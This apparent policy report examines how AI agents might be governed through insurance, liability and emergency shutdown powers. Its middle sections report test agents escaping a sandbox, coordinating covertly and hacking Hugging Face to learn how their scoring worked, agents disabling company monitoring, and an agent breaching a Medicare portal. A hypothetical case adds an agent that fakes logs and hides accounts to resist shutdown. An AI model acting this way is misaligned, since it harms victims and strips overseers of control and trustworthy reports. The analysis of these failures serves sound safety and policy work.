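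It would be more practical to require identification only for purchases that agents cannot do without, above all computing. A company renting out eight H100s has good reason to check whether its customer is human, and can afford to, while a corner shop has no need to. An unregistered agent would then have to find a provider that accepts cryptocurrency and does not check identity. That provider would still have to buy chips and electricity, usually with ordinary money, so its own bank or exchange could pressure it, much as the card networks pressured the banks that served spammers.

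## Insurers and liability

An insurer has reason to ask how safe an AI agent is, because it pays when the agent causes a loss that its policy covers, while a bank that handles the agent's payments has little reason to ask. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that because insurers pay for losses, they can do much of a safety regulator's work, and could sometimes do it better than the government.

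### How an insurer regulates its customers

An insurer can reject an applicant or offer cover only on conditions, such as keeping an AI agent away from the applicant's bank account. It then sets the premium, which can be lower for customers who take more care. It may send inspectors while the policy runs, and after an accident it can refuse to pay if the customer broke the conditions. Under many policies, the customer also pays a deductible, which is the first part of any loss.

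Insurers need these tools because people take less care when somebody else will pay for their losses, a problem called *moral hazard*. As Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance makes an activity safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents.

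An insurer cannot shut anything down, so insurance is a control point only where a law, a lender or a client requires cover. Elsewhere, a customer whose policy is cancelled can carry on without one.

### Why it depends on liability

Suppose a company's agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing other people a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a control that halves the chance is worth $50,000 a year. But if the company has only $2 million of assets, that is the most it can lose. Its expected loss is then $20,000 a year, and the control is worth only $10,000 a year to it. It would turn down a control costing $30,000 a year, even though this would save other people more than that. Lawyers call a company in this position *judgment-proof*.

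Compulsory insurance for the full $10 million can solve the problem. The insurer expects to pay out $100,000 a year without the control and $50,000 with it. If its inspectors can confirm that the control works, the insurer can cut the premium by up to $50,000, and the company gains by spending $30,000 on the control. If they can't, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to buy the control, so it would be less careful than it was with only its own $2 million at stake.

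The example also assumes that victims can make the company pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that an insurance requirement would not work without liability. If courts do not hold companies responsible for a kind of harm, insurers pay no claims for it, and premiums stop reflecting the risk.

Liability matters less when owners insure their own property, because the owner of a factory that burns down suffers a loss whether or not a court holds anyone liable. Insurers' oldest successes as regulators mostly involved this kind of insurance.

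### Boilers and fires

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than a thousand people. The following year businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. They borrowed the idea from Manchester, England, where an association of steam users had been inspecting its members' boilers since the 1850s. Hartford's inspectors examined a boiler before the company insured it and at intervals afterwards, and told the owner what to repair. Boiler insurers came to spend more on inspections than on claims.

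It is hard to tell how many explosions voluntary inspection prevented, because owners who asked for it were probably more careful than others and boilers were improving anyway. Governments also did not consider it enough. After an explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state made boiler rules compulsory, and other states later adopted a national code written by mechanical engineers. Insurers' inspectors then helped enforce the law.

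Fire insurers went further and tested products. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked his insurer to lower his premium because he had made his mill safer from fire, and the insurer refused. Allen persuaded other owners to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, which accepted only well-protected mills. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened a laboratory in Chicago with money from fire insurers to test electrical goods for fire risk. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark still appears on many appliances. Testing was worth paying for because one result applied to every copy of a product and insurers could share the cost.

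Insurers have also influenced how buildings are constructed. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that most home buyers cannot judge how well a house would withstand fire or high winds. Property insurers have rated local building codes and pressed towns to enforce stricter ones.

Testing could work for AI agents too, but the results would go out of date faster. A toaster stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a company can change the model behind its agents overnight, as OpenAI did when it moved some of its Dots agents' work to cheaper models.

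### Nuclear power

In the 1950s American utilities hesitated to build nuclear plants because they could not buy enough insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry it, directed claims to that cover and provided government money for larger accidents. Insurers responded by pooling their funds. Their pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premium where it finds problems. (IAEA inspectors, by contrast, look for diverted material, not for the risk of an accident.)

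The insurers appear to have judged the risk well. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running one reactor. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years. For a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

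Three Mile Island had a partial meltdown in 1979 despite good pricing by its insurer, American Nuclear Insurers. Since 1975, all operators had been required to contribute after a major accident at any plant, but they set up an effective body to police each other only after the meltdown, when they saw that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation. That body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects and grades plants. A mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only the institute's members and uses the inspections in setting premiums. The institute once got two top executives at a plant owner dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

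Trout regards this as one of the best examples of industry self-regulation and as evidence that mutuals do better than insurers with outside shareholders. But the government can revoke a plant's licence, and that threat gives the institute much of its authority. The insurers also bear only part of the risk. Adjusted for inflation, the most that American Nuclear Insurers will pay has hardly risen since 1957.

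### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar incidents, is the closest precedent for AI, but a less encouraging one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, found that insurers had done little to improve their customers' security in more than two decades.

One reason was that insurers lacked data. American companies had to report stolen personal data but could keep most other attacks secret. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Insurers that asked for more risked losing customers to less demanding rivals. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less for its cover.

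Many insurers require basic precautions, such as a second login step, but they often lack good evidence of which precautions work. This is partly because the lawyers they provide after an attack may discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, in case the victims sue.

Cyber insurers' profits are weak evidence that insurers are good regulators, because an insurer can protect itself by raising prices, limiting payouts and excluding the worst cases, none of which necessarily makes a customer harder to hack. By Trout's figures, the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry's losses that year were only about 32 percent of its premiums. When ransomware claims jumped around 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

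### The argument over regulation by insurance

Two American law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, argued in 2022 that hopes of regulation by insurance were too optimistic. They argued mainly that most of what insurers do about moral hazard only limits the harm that insurance itself has caused. A deductible, for example, makes customers more careful only by leaving them partly uninsured. To count as regulation, insurance would have to make people more careful than they would be without it.

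Competition also discourages insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival can offer the factory a lower premium the next year without having paid for the work. The customer might even decide it no longer needs insurance. An insurer that covers liability saves money whenever its customer avoids paying damages, whether by preventing accidents or by hiding the evidence. Insurers have sometimes encouraged customers to comply only superficially because the appearance of compliance helps in court.

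Defenders reply that insurers should be compared with real governments. In a version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that government regulators generally know no more than insurers and do not earn more for doing the job well. An insurer also keeps the savings from any accident it prevents before the policy expires. Trout adds that compulsory cover stops customers from dropping out, and that a single specialised insurer has no rivals to benefit from its work. Under strict liability, defendants must pay even if they were careful, so they have less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness.

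Some of the better evidence favours the defenders. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks in the United States, where some states paid for leaks from a public fund while others left owners to buy private insurance. Switching from the fund to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. Because the fund did not charge according to risk, the comparison does not address Abraham and Schwarcz's main point. It does show that pricing can change behaviour when an insurer can check simple facts such as a tank's age and type, but an AI agent's safety is much harder to check.

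### AI cover in late 2026

Until recently, many general business policies covered losses from AI because they did not mention it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any trained model that can create content or responses, including text and code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Lyons expects disputes over what counts as "arising out of" AI. For example, if a ladder maker used a chatbot to draft its safety instructions and a customer fell, the insurer might refuse to pay.

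A lawyer told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. These filings suggest that insurers will soon adopt the exclusions, but a filing does not remove anyone's cover. According to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, exclusions are also spreading through policies for professional mistakes, and most business customers have not checked theirs.

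Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their policies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. If the agent exploits a flaw and exposes private data, the company has suffered a loss with no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access. Traditional cyber policies usually assume a break-in, so it is unclear whether they would pay.

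A small market has grown to fill such gaps. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for problems such as false output or a model that performs worse than promised. AIUC combines insurance with AIUC-1, its own standard for agents, which requires testing and covers security, safety, reliability and other subjects. This resembles the fire insurers' laboratory, though a company that writes a standard and sells policies based on it has some reason to keep the standard easy to meet. The start-up Harbor plans to go further by monitoring every agent a customer runs, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that watches an agent continuously would not have to depend on questionnaires, as cyber insurers do, but it would see much of its customers' confidential work.

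Insurers have too little claims experience to tell whether any of this reduces losses. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to insurers, has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is even roughly right, insurers cannot just reuse their cyber requirements.

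Cover for catastrophes is even scarcer. Cyber insurance premiums are usually 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the maximum payout. Insurers told Trout that they might charge a leading AI developer 6 to 10 percent, or $12 million to $20 million a year for $200 million of cover. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

### Proposals for strict liability and compulsory cover

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), an Institute for Law & AI working paper, examines four ways American courts could make someone pay for harm caused by an AI agent.

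| Legal rule | Who pays | Difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who failed to take reasonable care | Users who misuse agents often cannot pay |
| Products liability | The seller of a defective product | An agent may count as a service, and courts judge a product's design much as they judge negligence |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Anyone who carries on the activity, however careful | No court has treated software development this way |
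| Employer's liability | The employer of a person who does wrong at work | The employer is liable only if the worker is, and no court has held software liable |

The third rule is a form of strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares it to the law on blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil and colleagues think courts probably won't extend it to AI agents without some major event, so they recommend that lawmakers impose strict liability for some AI harms and require insurance for certain uses.

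One proposal for disasters too large for anyone to insure is to allow punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 such near misses for every catastrophe costing $100 billion. Developers would have to pay $1 billion in punitive damages for each near miss to face the full expected cost. But nobody knows the real ratio, and a court would have to estimate it from very few cases.

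The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would impose strict liability when the most powerful AI systems cause catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that cannot fix the model.

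Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that more liability would make many AI systems safer, because insurers would know as little about AI risks as they did about hacking. They prefer California's 2025 law, which makes large developers report risks and safeguards but limits fines to $1 million even for major disasters. Months before that law passed, Weil and Arnold argued that transparency alone gives companies too little reason to act, since decades of clear climate science did not make oil companies cut emissions. The two policies can work together, because liability would give insurers a reason to use the data in developers' reports, which is the kind of data they lacked for hacking.

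The effect of compulsory cover depends on how a government designs it. If many companies had to buy about $100 million each, Trout expects that insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and that the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout instead proposes requiring only the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and banning them from using subsidiaries to provide it. Since no ordinary insurer is likely to sell that much, the developers would have to form a mutual, or the government would make insurers create a pool as they did for nuclear power. Such cover might improve a model before its release, but it would not give anyone control over copies of an open-weight model afterwards.

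### One model, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million, and should see more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the only risk is a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that costs each of them $1 million. The insurer still expects to lose $10 million a year, but it must be ready to pay $1 billion at once.

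The Claims Journal article reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events. Cyber insurers already exclude or limit many catastrophes for the same reason, since many companies depend on a few cloud and software providers. An insurer that kept the risk could limit how many users of one model it covers, which would encourage companies to use different models. The insurer would have less influence over the model's developer unless it insured the developer too.

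### Agents with nobody to sue

If an AI agent's owner can't be identified, an insurer has no policyholder to inspect and a victim has no one to sue. Strict liability does not help, because victims who no longer have to prove fault must still find someone who can pay. Weil and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to make people who might misuse AI carry insurance, especially if they use open-weight models. Even though cars have number plates, about one in seven American drivers was uninsured in 2022, according to the Insurance Research Council.

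A government could make cloud providers demand proof of insurance before renting out powerful servers, or hold them liable for harm done by customers they failed to identify. Liability would give a provider's insurer a reason to examine the provider's identity checks. Both rules would raise costs for honest customers, and neither would affect an AI agent running on a home computer.

Victims could still receive compensation. In Britain, motor insurers pay into a fund for people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A levy on computing power could finance a similar fund for victims of untraceable agents. Trout warns that funds financed by flat charges do not reward care, and the levy would not act as a penalty for the owner of an untraceable agent.

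## Emergency shutdown when many parties must act

Insurers and courts mostly act after someone has suffered a loss. An AI agent that is doing damage has to be stopped while it is running, but the people who notice the damage may have no control over the computers it runs on. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model repository Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face break-in

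OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment that should have had no open internet access, with some safeguards turned off so that the test would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, though nobody had asked them to.

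METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, had communicated on a message board they had made. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. METR, which evaluates AI models, took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could remove unpublished information from their report.

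Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, its staff fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. They could expel the agents from Hugging Face's systems but could not stop them at the source, because they did not know who was running the agents or even whether the model was closed or open-weight.

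Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Withdrawing open-weight models would therefore also take a useful tool away from defenders.

OpenAI had the power to stop the agents, but its staff did not realise they needed to use it.

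| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were probing the research network | Decided that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, and resumed hacking tests two days later |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
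| 19–20 July | A new alert led them to evidence that their own agents were involved | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 23 July | | Reported that they had shut down the research model's whole family and locked away its weights |
| 29 July | One more version of the model was still running | Shut it down |

OpenAI stopped the tests a week after the attack ended, and nobody at the company halted the attack while it was under way. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and that activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day.

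But OpenAI could make sure that the attack did not resume. The weights had stayed on its own computers, so it could end every process and move the stored copies somewhere more secure without another company's permission. Still, finding the last running version took nine days. If an agent had copied the weights to an outside server, OpenAI would also have needed help from whoever ran that server.

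Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Software can react faster than a person on call, but the problem on 27 June was that staff saw the warning and misjudged it. An automatic system would need a rule for telling dangerous behaviour from the many odd things that agents do in tests. It would also depend on monitoring, and OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had disabled some of its monitoring.

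### The Medicare portal

In another case, nobody noticed an AI agent's intrusion until long after it was over. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. On 19 June, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health scheme Medicare, and retrieved non-public files. The government says the agent did not obtain personal information.

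Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct the response to the break-in. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, and did so by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived and three months after the break-in.

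Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and manner of the notification unacceptable and ordered an urgent review, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the review would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. The government closed the portal and moved its data to safer systems.

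A power to shut down the agent would have been useless to Australia, because the agent had finished its work before anyone knew about it. Earlier notice would still have helped, because the flaw remained open for almost three months, including four weeks in which OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia did not.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had told the public about only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more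 than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI objected to being singled out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

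The state wants each of two OpenAI entities to pay $2,500 for every violation of the state's unfair competition law. The total would be only $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. The state also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a *public nuisance*, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. A judge who agreed could order the company to change how it tests models.

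Such an order could make the next incident less likely, but it would not help stop one already under way. California filed its suit four months after the attack, and a suit needs a defendant that a court can find.

### Six ways to stop an agent

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) examines how American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It arranges the options as a ladder, shown in the table, with more precise options higher up and those that cause more collateral damage lower down.

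| Step | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The model's developer, or the company using it | The agent hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect the agent or cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
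| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has itself been hacked |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the agent uses computers abroad |

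At OpenAI, the first step failed for weeks. Once it succeeded, the company could carry out the next two itself. With an open-weight model, the third step would be impossible from the start.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why authorities might reach the last step. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to act. The agent may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control.

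A capable agent could try to cause all four. If each of the first five steps failed one time in five (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, all five would fail together about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But an agent that can falsify its logs and impersonate an administrator may defeat several steps with the same trick, which would make it much more likely that all five fail. Emergency plans therefore need at least one step that does not rely on computers the agent may have compromised, such as having a technician unplug a machine.

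### An agent in a leased data centre

Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the steps can fail together. A medium-sized company licenses a closed model from its developer, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent. The company leases capacity in a colocation data centre, where many customers keep their servers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments that it describes as consulting fees.

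The company notices nothing, because the agent gives it false logs. Cancelling the agent's known accounts would not be enough, because the agent has created others under the company's genuine billing relationship. Checking the customer's identity would not have helped either, since the customer is who it claims to be. The developer's licence limits what the company may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch off the modified model.

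That leaves the operator of the building, which can reach the machines. But shutting them down would mean breaking a contract with a paying customer based on strangers' claims, and the customer's records would show nothing wrong. Many operators would want a court order, but the evidence for one would be scattered among hundreds of victims, some of whom might not yet know they had been hacked.

Cutting the site off from the internet would involve more companies. If six carriers served the building and each had an independent 95 percent chance of disconnecting it in time, the chance that at least one connection stayed up would be about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26). American law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but no president has used that power against the internet.

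Contracts could remove some of this delay more easily than new emergency powers could. A data centre's lease could name the people whose warning obliges the operator to disconnect a customer, and protect the operator from being sued if the warning proves wrong. The model's developer could also require such a lease in the model's licence.

The example is easier than some real cases would be, because the agent stays in one building. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order. Copying even a very large model such as Kimi K3 to another data centre can take less than 20 minutes, and most courts could not issue an order in that time.

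### Why electricity is a weak last resort

Data centres are built to survive power cuts, so cutting their grid supply is unlikely to stop the software running in them right away. Batteries take over at once and diesel generators start within a minute or so, usually with enough fuel on site for at least a day. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own supplies almost simultaneously. Most of their customers noticed nothing, but the grid suddenly lost 1,500 megawatts of demand and its operators had to act to keep it stable.

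Some AI data centres also generate much of their own electricity. Morales (2026) reports in *New Jersey hits Microsoft-linked AI data center with record fine* that one site had installed 62 generators without permits and an illegal fuel tank holding 1.5 million gallons. The state fined it $1.07 million and set a 45-day deadline for shutdown. That was an ordinary environmental case, and officials would move faster in an emergency. Even so, disconnecting such a site from the grid might not turn off any servers. Someone would also have to enter the building and stop the generators.

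The law is another obstacle. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly enough. Emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep the grid working. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2025 under which its grid operator can cut off large new users, including data centres, when the state is short of power. A data centre can satisfy the purpose of that law by switching to its own generators, which keep the agent inside it running.

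The paper argues that the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but officials first have to find the building, gather evidence and show that the danger justifies the harm to the site's other customers, which might include a hospital. In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore these obstacles. The paper is about less extreme cases, where an agent is doing serious damage and the law still applies.

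### How defenders shut down botnets

Police and security companies have experience stopping software that runs on other people's machines, including *botnets*, which are networks of infected computers controlled by a criminal. Two of the largest shutdown efforts targeted the Conficker and Emotet botnets.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers in over 190 countries. Each day, every infected machine generated the same list of 250 web domains and checked them for instructions. The criminals needed to register only one of these domains to send instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm chose the names, so they could calculate future lists. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the names first.

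In March 2009 the criminals responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 top-level domains, including national ones such as .uk. The group had only weeks to persuade the registries to help, and most did. The group largely prevented the criminals from using the botnet, though they still updated some machines, partly by passing new code directly between infected computers.

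Emotet's operators infected computers through email attachments and sold access to those computers, including to ransomware gangs. In January 2021, police in eight countries seized control of several hundred of its servers in a coordinated operation. Infected computers then began contacting police-controlled servers, and German police used this connection to send the computers an update that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April.

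| | Conficker | Emotet |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Infections at about 7 million internet addresses in late 2009 | Over 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021 |
| Who acted | Companies, volunteers and domain registries in over 100 countries | Police and prosecutors in eight countries |
| What they took from the criminals | Domain names | Servers |
| Who cleaned the computers | Their owners, if anyone | Police, through Emotet's own update system |
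| What survived | Nearly a million infected computers six years later | Most of the people behind it, who were running a new version within ten months |

In 2015, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten studied the aftermath of Conficker and found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. The criminals had abandoned the botnet by then, so the remaining copies did little harm, but nobody had managed to remove them all.

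Emotet almost vanished for ten months. In November 2021, its operators began rebuilding it with the help of another botnet, TrickBot. By March 2022, researchers had counted about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries, less than a tenth of the earlier total. The interruption was still a considerable benefit to the people Emotet would have attacked.

Both operations exploited the software's need to contact its makers. An agent that sends requests to a closed model has a similar weakness, because the model's developer can refuse those requests. An agent with its own copy of an open-weight model does not need to contact anyone for instructions, so there may be no server to seize and no update system that could remove it. People who install an AI agent also probably want to keep it, whereas few people wanted Emotet on their computers.

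### The dispute over shutdown powers

Half of American adults said AI development should pause in a September 2026 poll taken after the summer's incidents. Lawmakers have proposed several ways to give someone the power to stop a dangerous system.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in Congress, would require companies to be able to shut down rogue models. DW explains that a company would do this by disabling or slowing a number of technical processes, not by using a physical switch. An article on the website of Lieu's office also supports deadlines for reporting incidents, with seven days for a report to reach the responsible government department and 48 hours for the department to inform Congress of the most serious ones. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded, much longer than a seven-day limit would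 have allowed.

California's legislature passed a broader shutdown requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down certain customers' models. The duty on developers would not have covered copies of open-weight models on other people's computers, but the duty on cluster operators could have affected some of those copies.

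California's 2025 law, SB 53, instead requires developers to report certain incidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, note that these include loss of control. But the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack would probably not have qualified on that ground.

Opponents think a kill switch could itself be dangerous, as a Washington Examiner opinion article about Lieu's bill claims in its title, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). One reason for concern is that a hacker or a hostile government could use the switch to turn off AI systems that hospitals and power companies rely on. The risk grows with the number of systems that one command can stop, so requiring each company to be able to stop its own models creates less of this risk than giving the government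 a single switch.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The answers depend on each other. A company can reasonably stop one of its own agents on a suspicion, because it can restart the agent an hour later. Shutting down a model that millions of people use needs stronger evidence, and probably a decision by someone other than a company that would lose money from the shutdown.

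Stix and colleagues offer one way to decide when a shutdown is justified. They grade incidents by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The Medicare breach was minor on both counts. An agent that was doing little damage but copying itself to new servers would score low on severity and high on persistence, which might justify acting early, while there were few copies to find.

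Colgan and colleagues instead criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Lieu's bill could work well for a model on its developer's own computers, but it would do much less for the modified agent in the leased data centre, because the developer could not carry out an order to stop it.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the objection that Britain would remain at the mercy of systems created in the United States. That is a good argument against relying on a national switch, though Britain could still use one to shut down data centres within its borders.

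On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead proposed the "Manchester Compact", an international agreement under which countries would commit to human control of AI. Britain hopes to negotiate it during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prompt disclosure between countries would have helped Australia, but an agreement on principles would not by itself let one country order a shutdown in another.

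### The order that cut off Fable

The United States has shown that it can make a company withdraw a model. Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's 2026 letter about export licences. This did not halt the models, since Anthropic still had the weights and could restore access once the government allowed it. The order worked because one American company controlled every authorised copy.

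*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based on a June 2026 workshop, describes the main international reaction to the episode as concern that the United States held a "kill switch" over other countries' access to AI. The model's possible dangers received less attention. The episode strengthened the case abroad for "AI sovereignty", which usually means securing access to foreign models while building some domestic capacity, often with open-weight models.

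Each use of this power may therefore weaken it. A country that replaces Fable with an open-weight model in its own data centres no longer depends on the United States, which cannot shut that model down in an emergency. Other governments would have less reason to switch if the United States limited such orders to defined dangers, explained them and let a court review them. The Stanford memo expresses doubt that these governments would believe American assurances at present.

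### Agents that nobody is responsible for stopping

Every proposal so far involves ordering someone to act. *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a report that the American think tank CNAS published in autumn 2026, is about agents that pay for and move their own computing. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) summarises the report's argument as a warning about agents that never stop, rather than agents that go wrong during a task.

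The Hugging Face agents were of the second kind, and their attack faded as their runs ended. A self-sovereign agent has no such end point. It also has no operator to carry out the first steps of the Brown ladder, so authorities would have to start with the data centres that host it, probably in several countries.

The spread of AI agents that copy themselves may be reversible while they still have to buy computing from companies that can refuse them. But a shutdown would have to reach nearly all the copies at about the same time, as the police did with Emotet's servers. Suppose a raid removed 998 of an agent's 1,000 copies, and the two survivors could copy themselves twice as fast as the authorities could find them. Under the birth-death model that applies to Level 3 agents, the population would have a three in four chance of growing back.

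## Limiting access or preparing for harm

If a shutdown cannot reach every copy of a dangerous agent, governments can still try to keep such capabilities away from most people. Or they can make power grids, hospitals and software harder to damage, accepting that the capabilities will spread. The two approaches compete for money and attention, and some measures that help one hinder the other.

### The argument for limiting access

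Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, set out the first approach in detail. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI could let a few people do harm on a scale that once took a state.
2. Defences may lag behind the attacks.
3. Governments and companies can still narrow access to the AI that would make such attacks possible.
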